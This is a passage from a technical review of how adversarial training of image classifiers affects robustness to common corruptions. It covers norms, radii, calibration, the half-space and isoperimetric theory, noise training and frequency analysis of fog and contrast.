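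The effect of network size is harder to isolate. Kireev and colleagues repeated their search for the best radius with a WideResNet-28-10 in place of the ResNet-18. Corruption accuracy rose by 2.1 points for both norms (to 85.5% for L2 and 84.8% for L-infinity) and by 1.0 point for standard training, so the larger network helped adversarial training somewhat more. At a fixed L2 radius of 0.5, their ResNet-18 scored 79.4% and the WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data scored 84.90%, but the two networks were also trained differently.

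Training details can matter more than model size. The WideResNet-34-10 from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) scores 80.12% without extra data, 3.8 points more than the larger WideResNet-70-16 with L-infinity training. Its clean accuracy is 88.71%, which is 8.6 points above its corruption accuracy, a gap similar to those of the other models.

All six large networks were trained at the usual radii, so the leaderboard can't show which radius is best for a large network with plenty of data. If extra data reduces the clean accuracy lost by training at a large radius, the best radius might well be larger than 0.1.

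### Does the norm matter?

On the leaderboard, L2-trained models score much higher on corrupted images than L-infinity-trained models. With the same network and data, the gap is 8.5 points without extra data, and 5.8 and 5.4 points in two comparisons with it. About two-thirds of the gap also appears on clean images, and the comparison is uneven because the L-infinity limit allows much larger changes to an image.

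Most of the advantage of L2 training disappears when each norm is used at its own best radius. Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 83.4% with L2 training and 82.7% with L-infinity training, and the difference was also 0.7 points for their larger network and for ImageNet photographs. With AugMix, the difference was 0.5 points without the consistency loss and zero with it. The 0.7-point difference is small but probably real, because it is larger than the usual variation between training runs.

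The difference narrows further when the training perturbations have about the same L2 length. The single-step L-infinity attack at 1/255 changes every input value by the full 1/255, which gives an L2 length of √3072/255, or about 0.22, before clipping. L2 training at a radius of 0.2 scored 82.9%, almost the same as the 82.7% for L-infinity training at 1/255. The size of the training perturbations seems to matter much more than the norm that limits them.

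### Training against several norms at once

A network that resists several kinds of attack might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar damage too. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained ResNet-18 networks against L-infinity attacks of 0.03, L2 attacks of 0.5, and L1 attacks of 12, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. They compared three ways of combining the attacks:

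- "Max" runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on whichever result gives the highest loss.
- "Average" trains on the results of all three attacks.
- Multi steepest descent, their own method, builds a single attack. At each step it tries a move suited to each norm, projects each result back into that norm's region, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under all attacks | Corruption accuracy |
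|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3% | 15.6% | 75.0% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 27.5% | 82.7% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 57.8% |
| All three, max | 81.0% | 34.9% | 70.8% |
| All three, average | 84.6% | 40.6% | 76.8% |
| All three, steepest descent | 81.1% | 47.0% | 74.2% |

The network with standard training scored 66.0% on corruptions. In the third column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in every norm.

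Multi steepest descent, which covers more kinds of attack than L2 training alone, resists attacks best but does worse on corruptions. Its accuracy is 19.5 points higher than that of L2 training under attack, but 8.5 points lower on CIFAR-10-C. It is also 9.1 points lower on clean images, so corruption accuracy again falls by about as much as clean accuracy.

The L1 network is the only one that does worse on corruptions than standard training. Its accuracy was 69.1% against the L1 attack used in its training, but dropped to 7.9% once Maini and colleagues added other attacks within the same limit. Like adversarial logit pairing, this defence fails against stronger attacks, but here accuracy on corruptions also fell. Success against the attack used in training therefore does not reliably predict how a network will handle corruptions.

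### Why results at 8/255 disagree

Four comparisons between standard training and L-infinity training at or very near 8/255, all without extra data, give four different answers:

| Source | Standard | Adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues | 74.5% | 73.8% | −0.7 |
| RobustBench | 73.5% | 76.4% | +2.9 |
| Ford and colleagues | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |
| Maini and colleagues | 66.0% | 75.0% | +9.0 |

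The largest gain comes mostly from a weak baseline. Maini and colleagues used the same architecture as Kireev and colleagues, and the two groups' adversarially trained networks differ by only 1.2 points, while their standard networks differ by more than eight. Training schedules may have contributed, since Kireev and colleagues trained for 150 passes through the data and Maini and colleagues trained their adversarial networks for 50.

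The baselines in Ford et al. and Kireev et al. are similar, but the adversarially trained networks differ by seven points. Kireev et al. attribute this gap to their smaller network and different training settings. Ford et al. tested a Wide ResNet with 87.3% clean accuracy, whereas the ResNet-18 in Maini et al. reached only 83.3% at almost the same radius, which suggests that small networks lose more clean accuracy when trained at 8/255.

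Ford and colleagues' average leaves out Gaussian noise and frost, but this probably doesn't explain their better result. In the L2 experiments at radius 0.5, the adversarially trained model gained 36.7 points on Gaussian noise and lost 0.9 on frost, so including both would more likely raise the average gain than lower it.

The RobustBench comparison uses two different architectures, so the 2.9-point change combines the effects of adversarial training and a larger network. Whether adversarial training at 8/255 improves or reduces corruption robustness depends on the baseline, the architecture and the training schedule. The evidence for a benefit at small radii is stronger, because Kireev and colleagues found it for both norms and in two architectures, with the baseline trained in the same way.

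### Confidence on corrupted images

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. To measure departures from this, Kireev and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |,

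where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, and accuracy(b) and confidence(b) are averages within the bin. Lower is better.

| Training | ECE on clean images | ECE on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| L2, 0.1 | 3.7% | 10.5% |

Adversarial training makes calibration slightly worse on clean images and much better on corrupted ones. The advantage on corrupted images remains after temperature rescaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. Kireev and colleagues fitted this constant on clean test images, and rescaling lowered the calibration error on corrupted images to 11.3% for standard training and 5.8% for L2 adversarial training.

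The improvement seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. All the CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On corrupted images, this gives an average confidence of about 91% for the standard network and about 94% for the L2 network. By this estimate, the L2 network is slightly more confident than the standard one but much more accurate.

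Calibration error also keeps falling as the radius grows, even after corruption accuracy has started to decline. Lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier, because a network that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The improvement did not fully carry over to ImageNet, where L2 training lowered the error only from 10.0% to 9.4% and L-infinity training raised it to 12.4%.

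Good calibration matters most when a system can decline to answer, for example by passing doubtful images to a person. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) studies adversarial training for such systems. It tests whether a network's uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones on clean, attacked and corrupted images, because a network can keep its accuracy even when its uncertainty no longer gives a useful ranking of which answers to trust.

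### CIFAR-100-C and newer methods

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* uses both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The studies that shaped the debate, by Ford and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues, and Maini and colleagues, report results for CIFAR-10-C but not for CIFAR-100-C. The best radius for adversarial training could be different on CIFAR-100-C. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class and finer distinctions between classes, so clean accuracy may fall faster as the radius grows. A radius sweep like Kireev and colleagues' would settle this with little compute, because single-step adversarial training takes less than twice as long as standard training.

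Some newer work uses corruptions to compare adversarial training methods. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) proposes a method that organises a network's internal features around a reference point for each class. The paper tests several adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C without further tuning, and its own method has the highest accuracy at all five severities. It averages over all 19 corruption types, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those above. This ranking can identify the better defence, but measuring the effect of adversarial training also requires a network trained without it on the same architecture and data, and preferably adversarial training at several radii.

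## Why errors in random noise imply nearby adversarial examples

A network trained against L2 attacks of length 0.1 also makes fewer errors on images with Gaussian noise more than 50 times that length. Ford and colleagues explain this geometrically. If a classifier gets even a few noisy copies of an image wrong, and the boundary between its classes is roughly flat, it must also misclassify some image very close to the clean one. Moving the boundary farther from the clean image also reduces errors in noise.

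### The half-space formula

Suppose the classifier is linear and has two classes. Its margin on an image x is g(x) = w·x + b, and it classifies x correctly when g(x) is positive. Its errors fill a half-space, the region on the far side of a flat boundary.

Now add Gaussian noise σξ, where ξ contains 3,072 independent standard normal numbers. The margin becomes

g(x + σξ) = g(x) + σ(w·ξ).

The term w·ξ is a single normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The classifier makes an error when this term pushes the margin below zero, which happens with probability

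μ = Φ( −g(x) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than t. An attacker, by contrast, would move the image straight towards the boundary and reach it at a distance of D = g(x)/‖w‖₂. Substituting D gives μ = Φ(−D/σ), or

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

In Ford and colleagues' example, the classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

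A linear classifier with ten classes has up to nine such boundaries around an image. If each accounts for an equal share of the 1% error rate, the nearest error is about 0.31 away instead of 0.23, so the conclusion hardly changes.

The formula applies to one image at a time. An average error rate of 1% over a test set could mean that the classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of every image, or that it misclassifies every noisy copy of 1% of the images and no copies of the rest. Using the formula therefore requires measuring the error rate separately for each image.

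### Why high dimension creates the gap

Gaussian noise moves an image by about σ in each of 3,072 perpendicular directions. The squares of these movements add up, so the total length is σ√3072. But only movement along w changes the margin, and the noise moves the image by only about σ in that direction. An attacker can put the whole change along w.

The gap disappears in three dimensions, where noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.17 and an error 0.23 away is farther from the image than most noisy copies are. The distance to the error depends only on σ and μ, while the length of the noise grows with the square root of the dimension.

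Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already derived this relationship in another form in *Robustness of classifiers*. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, changing the predicted class by moving an image in a random direction takes a distance on the order of √d times the distance to the nearest error. An attacker who can use any combination of m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so 31 random directions are enough to find an error about ten times as far away as the nearest.

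They proved similar bounds for curved boundaries, if the curvature is small enough. The bounds require a flatter boundary when the attacker has fewer directions to use. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 15,000 times the distance to the nearest error. They did not measure curvature in the full image space, but they tested the √(d/m) prediction on 1,000 images per network. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the measured distance averaged 1.01 times the prediction when the attacker could use a quarter of all directions, and 1.10 times when it could use a hundredth of them.

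### What is true of every classifier

The half-space formula assumes a flat boundary. A theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no such assumption, but it describes a different distance. Let E be any set of errors, and let μ be the share of noisy copies of a clean image that fall in E. If μ is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

with equality when E is a half-space. If μ is one half or more, the median distance is 0.

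The name comes from an older problem about fencing off a field. Among all fields of a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. Here the problem is to find, among all error sets that catch a given share of noisy copies, the one with the fewest noisy copies close to it. The answer is a half-space. In its more general form, the inequality gives the share of noisy copies that lie within any distance ε of an error:

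P( distance to E ≤ ε ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ ).

With μ = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and the usual L2 radius of 0.5, this share is at least 99.6%. A classifier that gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong can therefore be attacked on nearly all the others, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. To keep even half of the copies farther than 0.5 from an error, its error rate would have to be below about three in ten million. Ford and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks on noisy images requires an error rate in noise of essentially zero.

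The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 varies little in length, and only about 1% of noisy copies would land outside that ball. A typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the clean image would be 5.71 from one. Errors in noise therefore prove that adversarial examples exist near noisy images. Whether they also exist near clean images, which researchers normally attack, depends on the shape of the decision boundary.

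Ford and colleagues also checked how close real networks come to the theorem's limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy with 200 steps of PGD and took the median distance to an error. In all five networks they tested, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these distances were close to the largest that the error rates in noise allow. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made noisy images harder to attack mainly by reducing those error rates.

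### How closely CIFAR-10 networks follow the formula

To test the half-space formula on clean images, Ford and colleagues found, for each image, the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with PGD. For a linear classifier, the distance would be 2.33 times that noise level. Most images came out close to this line, whether the network had standard training, noise training or adversarial training. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. (PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter.)

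In one of their examples, an ordinarily trained network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 from the clean image, and PGD found one at 0.12. The misclassified copies were typically about 2.8 from the clean image, but the average of a large number of them was only 0.33 away and was still misclassified. This is what would happen if the errors filled a half-space, because the average of points on one side of a flat boundary stays on that side, while the noise parallel to the boundary cancels out.

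Other examples fit less well. For another CIFAR-10 image, the paper reports an error at a distance of 0.159 and a prediction of 0.081, based on 0.21% of noisy copies being classified as a frog at σ = 0.04. These figures are inconsistent, because an error rate of 0.21% gives a prediction of 0.115, while 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%. A misplaced decimal point seems likely. The error PGD found is 1.4 times as far away as predicted if 0.21% is correct, and 2 times as far if 2.1% is. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the prediction was 0.246, and an attack aimed at the same wrong class found an error at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The formula gives the right scale for most images but can be far off for a particular one.

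### Why the MNIST network breaks the rule

The adversarially trained MNIST network, which did worse in noise than an ordinary one, departs from the formula because it rounds pixels towards black or white. If the cut-off is 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot turn a black pixel white. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes a black pixel past 0.5 about 5% of the time, which would turn about 37 of the 784 pixels in an all-black image white. Because the network barely responds to small changes but responds sharply to larger ones, its behaviour near the clean image poorly predicts its behaviour in strong noise.

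Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training had mixed effects on the network's accuracy under other random changes. It raised accuracy on randomly warped digits from 89.5% to 93.2%, but lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 47.1% when noise was confined to the 100 directions in which the digits vary most. The isoperimetric inequality holds for this network, as it does for any other, but here errors in noise do not imply errors near clean images.

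### Why small attacks help with large noise, and noise training can fail at small noise

The half-space formula makes the success of adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 less surprising. Here is the error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 for boundaries at three distances:

| Distance to the boundary | Share of noisy copies wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.13% |

Moving the boundary back by 0.1 cuts the errors to a seventh or less, even though the noise is 5.54 long.

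Training on noise does not improve adversarial robustness in the way that adversarial training improves robustness to noise. Kireev and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise of a fixed strength nearly always has about the same length, so noise training minimises the average loss on the surface of a sphere around each image. This does not control the loss inside the sphere. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss anywhere within a much smaller ball around the image.

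Kireev and colleagues added noise of every strength from σ = 0 to 0.1 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and averaged the loss at each strength. For a network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, the loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on images with less noise than it had trained on. They call this σ-overfitting. It is another departure from the half-space model, in which reducing the noise never turns mostly correct predictions into mostly wrong ones. The network trained against L2 attacks at radius 0.1 did not show this effect.

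A simple remedy is to add noise to only half of the training images:

| Corruption | Standard training | Noise on every image | Noise on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Impulse noise | 51.4% | 76.8% | 87.3% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Zoom blur | 79.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 58.4% | 66.3% |
| All 15 types | 74.6% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

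Clean accuracy also rose, from 92.5% with noise on every image to 93.2% with noise on half. The noise rows overstate robustness to new corruptions, because the networks had trained on noise. The blur rows don't have that problem, and they show that adding noise to only half the images turns a loss in accuracy into a gain. This is probably because blurred images contain no added noise, and a network trained only on noisy images has never seen an image without it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the clean images, because Kireev and colleagues chose the best noise strength for each method, which was 0.05 with noise on every image and 0.1 with noise on half.

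On their 100-class subset of ImageNet, training with noise on every image lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, even at the best of ten noise strengths, while training with noise on half the images raised it to 55.2%. The remedy was incomplete, because the loss of the network trained with noise on half the images still peaked at around σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45. Ford and colleagues varied the noise strength between images, so their networks also trained on weak noise.

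Distance to the boundary does not explain all of the benefit of adversarial training. For very small changes to the input, noise training and adversarial training both penalise large gradients of the loss. When Kireev and colleagues used that penalty alone, accuracy rose to 67.6% on Gaussian noise and 78.3% over all 15 corruption types. L2 adversarial training reached 83.4% on both.

### Why the argument does not extend to fog, contrast or blur

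Gaussian noise is unusual because it is equally strong in every direction, so it perturbs the input along any direction the network is sensitive to. The other noise types in CIFAR-10-C also disturb each value independently, so a similar argument should apply to them.

Contrast reduction has no random part, so there is no error rate to put into the formula. If a model misclassifies an image at severity 5, we know only that an error lies within about 9.5 of the clean image, the typical distance contrast reduction moves an image at that severity. We can't tell whether there is also an error within 0.5. The same problem arises with defocus blur and brightness.

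Fog does have a random part, but its clouds are smooth, so most of their variation lies in relatively few directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the earlier theory to noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together, as well as to sparse noise and rounding errors. The conclusion is weaker for noise concentrated in few directions. As a rough calculation, noise with the same total length of 5.54 spread over only 31 directions has a standard deviation of about 1 in each. For a linear classifier, a 1% error rate then guarantees an error within a distance of 2.3 instead of 0.23. The fog corruption also lowers contrast and brightens the picture, which this calculation leaves out.

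In experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training moved errors farther from the clean images but lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast reduction from 85.7% to 55.3%, and on the most severe fog from 76.6% to 44.2%. They acknowledge that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise. Their argument supports a link between adversarial robustness and robustness to noise, which makes up three of the 15 main corruption types, but not to corruptions in general.

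Even for noise, the link is weaker for L-infinity attacks than for L2 attacks. This also limits *random smoothing*, a defence that provably guarantees robustness to small changes by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that guaranteeing an L-infinity radius of ε this way is almost as hard as guaranteeing an L2 radius of ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that L2 radius is 1.74. The noise required grows with the number of pixels and eventually obscures the image.

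### Noise as a check on claimed defences

Some defences appear to work only because they leave PGD without a useful gradient. Testing with random noise doesn't use gradients, so it avoids this problem. A defence that really moves errors away from clean images should normally also reduce errors in noise.

Ford and colleagues applied this test to several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, noise removal, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so running the test could have revealed the problem before publication. In the published version of their paper, they recommend measuring error in noisy images because it takes little computation, whereas finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard for every test image.

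The test can be wrong in both directions. It would reject the MNIST network, which resists small L-infinity changes but fails in noise, and it can pass a network that was trained on noise and is still easy to attack. If a boundary is 0.5 away and σ is 0.05, a linear classifier gets about one noisy copy in 10²³ wrong. No experiment would find such an error, but an attacker could reach one at the usual L2 radius. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) gives a more general theory. When most images are some distance from the boundary, random changes much larger than an attack may never reveal that the attack exists. A poor result in noise is a good reason to doubt a new defence, but a defence with a good result still has to be tested with a strong attack.

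### Where the errors in noise come from

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) accepts that errors in noise are a natural explanation for adversarial examples, but says this doesn't explain why the errors in noise occur. The paper attributes adversarial examples to patterns in images that help predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse, and argues that a network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns.

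Ford and colleagues found evidence that part of the problem is poor generalisation from the training images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. By the half-space formula, an image's nearest error lies beyond an L2 distance of 0.5 only if its error rate at about σ = 0.21 is at most 1%. A network that makes so many errors on new noisy images is far from meeting that condition for most of them.

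More training data might close this gap. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested noise training with almost unlimited data. They generated 66 million 60-by-60-pixel pictures of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to tell whether a curve crosses itself. With standard training it was 98.75% accurate, but a PGD attack with an L2 radius of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%. Training with noise of σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%, a much larger improvement than Ford and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that were hard to judge anyway.

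Kindermans and Staats give a different explanation from the half-space argument. They argue that attacks push images outside the range of pictures the network was trained on, and that training on noise widens that range. The two explanations are compatible, since training on noise can also move the boundary. PGD still found many more errors than random noise of the same length, which they attribute partly to the isoperimetric inequality.

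The benefit was somewhat smaller for larger images. At 120 by 120 pixels, noise training gave 96.50% accuracy at a radius of 0.15. These images have four times as many pixels as the smaller ones, so the same change per pixel doubles the radius to 0.30, where accuracy was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* is more pessimistic. It finds that in high-dimensional problems, noise training reduces accuracy by more than its small gain in adversarial robustness seems to justify, and suggests reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise.

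## Why adversarial training helps with noise and hurts with fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on frosted-glass blur from 57% to 80% and on shot noise from 68% to 83%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 73%. They suggest that the training makes a network rely more on coarse patterns, which survive noise and blur, and less on fine detail. Later experiments confirm much of this shift but show that it can't fully explain the losses on fog and contrast.

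### Gains and losses by corruption type

These are some of the accuracies behind the averages and the mCE reversal reported earlier. Each corruption figure covers all five severities.

| Images | Standard | Adversarial | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 79.1% |
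| Pixelate | 73.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |

The adversarially trained network loses 9.0 points of accuracy on clean images. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruption types on which it loses more, and on contrast it loses 5.3 points. The pattern is clearer with training on Gaussian noise, which lowers accuracy by only 2.6 points on clean images but by 18.0 on fog and 25.2 on contrast.

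Ford and colleagues report a 30-point loss on contrast from adversarial training at severity 5, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.3-point loss here. Their standard network did better on contrast at severity 5, the harshest level, than Yin and colleagues' standard network did on average over all five severities.

Small training radii give better evidence that the damage is specific to these corruptions. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, L2 training at a radius of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points but lowered accuracy on fog from 88.5% to 77.5% and on contrast from 76.4% to 63.5%. Even a radius of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast but barely changed it on brightness. At a radius of 0.5, accuracy fell to 61.5% on fog and 50.5% on contrast.

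The drop in accuracy on fog is avoidable. AdvProp, the method with separate normalisation layers, kept accuracy on fog at 88.2%, but its accuracy on contrast fell to 68.6%.

### Spatial frequency and the Fourier heat map

Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture, which for a width of 32 pixels ranges from 0, a uniform shade, to 16, where neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies make up fine texture and sharp edges. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each wave is. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has about the same energy at every frequency.

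A Fourier heat map shows how well a network copes with each frequency. Yin and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Choose a frequency (i, j), with i cycles in one direction and j in the other.
2. Make the wave U(m, n) = a · cos(2π(im + jn)/32 + φ), where m and n are the pixel's coordinates, φ shifts the wave sideways and a gives it an L2 norm of 1.
3. Add it to a test image to get x + rvU. Here v is the chosen strength and r is +1 or −1 at random. Each colour channel gets its own r.
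4. Record the network's error rate over 1,000 test images and colour the map at position (i, j) accordingly.
5. Repeat for every frequency, with the lowest at the centre of the map.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used perturbations of size v = 4, eight times the usual L2 attack radius. The network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian noise training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but somewhat increased them at the very lowest.

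In a second test, Yin and colleagues replaced the single waves with Gaussian noise, filtered to a chosen band of frequencies and rescaled to an L2 norm of 8. The standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the band contained only the lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better when it contained high frequencies.

### The evidence for a shift to low frequencies

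The corruptions that adversarial training helps with mostly change an image's high frequencies. Noise adds fine variation, and blur removes fine detail. Fog and contrast reduction mostly change low frequencies. A network that depends on low frequencies should therefore do better on noise and blur, and worse on fog and contrast reduction.

To test this without attacks or noise, Yin and colleagues trained networks with either a low-pass or a high-pass filter in front of them. The low-pass filter removed everything above about 7 cycles in either direction. The high-pass filter was much milder and removed only the waves with almost no variation in one of the two directions.

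| Images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The low-pass filter reproduces the pattern, raising accuracy on noise and blur and lowering it on fog and contrast. This is good evidence for the frequency explanation, because the networks differ only in the detail available to them. The high-pass filter lowers accuracy on everything, but by much less on fog and contrast than on noise.

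To compare all the corruption types, Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption's energy is at high frequency. If C(x) is the corrupted version of image x, the share is

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²,

where H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. They averaged it over all test images and severities. The larger the share, the more a network tended to gain from adversarial training, noise training or the low-pass filter.

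The boundary between high and low frequency is a choice, and papers set it differently. The filter H keeps waves with at least three cycles in both directions. These waves occupy 27² of the 32² positions on the map, so independent noise scores about 71%. By this definition, even the finest vertical stripes count as low frequency, because they don't vary from top to bottom. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, a 2026 paper that uses heat maps on CIFAR-10 to compare sparse networks, counts a wave as low frequency if its cycles in the two directions add up to at most 8.

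### Training on fog's frequencies makes fog worse

If frequency were all that mattered, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues made such "fog noise" by measuring how strongly the fog corruption changes each frequency and drawing random waves of matching strength. Training on it had the opposite effect:

| Fog severity | Standard training | Trained on fog noise |
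|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, as the network's heat map shows, but not to fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the information in photographs is at low frequencies.

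Brightness is another problem for the frequency explanation, because its frequency balance is nearly the same as contrast's but L2 adversarial training can hurt accuracy on it far less. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, scored each CIFAR-10-C corruption by its balance of low to high frequencies. Contrast scored 12.14 and brightness 12.01, against 3.68 for shot noise. In Kireev and colleagues' results, L2 training at a radius of 0.1 lowers accuracy by 12.9 points on contrast and only 1.3 on brightness.

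The formulas for the corruptions suggest a reason. Contrast reduction moves every value the same fraction of the way towards its channel's average, so it weakens every frequency in the picture by the same fraction and leaves the average colour unchanged. It counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs are mostly low frequency.

At severity 5, contrast reduction moves a picture by an average of 9.51 in L2 norm, which is 85% of its distance from a blank picture in its average colours and leaves it only about 1.7 away. Adversarial training and noise training both teach a network not to respond to small changes, and a low-contrast picture differs only slightly from a blank one. Fog has a similar effect, because at severity 5 it keeps only 40% of the picture's contrast. The brightness corruption leaves most of the contrast intact.

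This would also explain the fog-noise result. Fog noise adds cloud-like variation to a picture without reducing its contrast, so a network trained on it learns to ignore weak, coarse variation, which is much of what remains of a picture in real fog. But the low-pass filter lowers accuracy on contrast without any such training, so frequency must matter too. Researchers could separate the two causes by testing fog's loss of contrast and its random cloud separately.

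### Changing the balance of frequencies directly

Adversarial training changes more about a network than the frequencies it relies on. Chan and colleagues tried to change only those. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how sensitive the network is to each pixel, and calculated the gradient's strength Mᵢ at each frequency. Along one row of the spectrum, their measure of low-frequency bias is

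B = Πᵢ Mᵢ^αᵢ,

where the exponent αᵢ falls evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. They added up these products over all rows and columns and trained the network to minimise

L(θ, x, y) − λ log B.

A positive λ favours low frequencies, and a negative one favours high frequencies.

They tested this on its own and in combination with single-step adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 8/255:

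| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 48.7% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Standard, low-frequency bias | 93.1% | 54.3% | 86.6% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| Single-step adversarial | 84.8% | 69.4% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 0.0% |
| Single-step adversarial, low-frequency bias | 79.9% | 76.6% | 56.6% | 42.0% | 46.3% |
| PGD adversarial | 79.3% | 75.2% | 56.4% | 41.2% | 49.6% |

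With standard training, the low-frequency bias improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruption types and lowered mCE from 100 to 95.8, but accuracy under attack stayed at zero. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy on 17 of the 19 types, and accuracy under attack was close to zero (0.08%, compared with 0.13% without the bias).

The formula for B helps explain why. Its exponents add up to zero, so doubling the whole gradient leaves B unchanged. The extra term therefore changes the mix of frequencies in the gradient without making the gradient smaller. An attack succeeds when the gradient is large compared with the network's margin.

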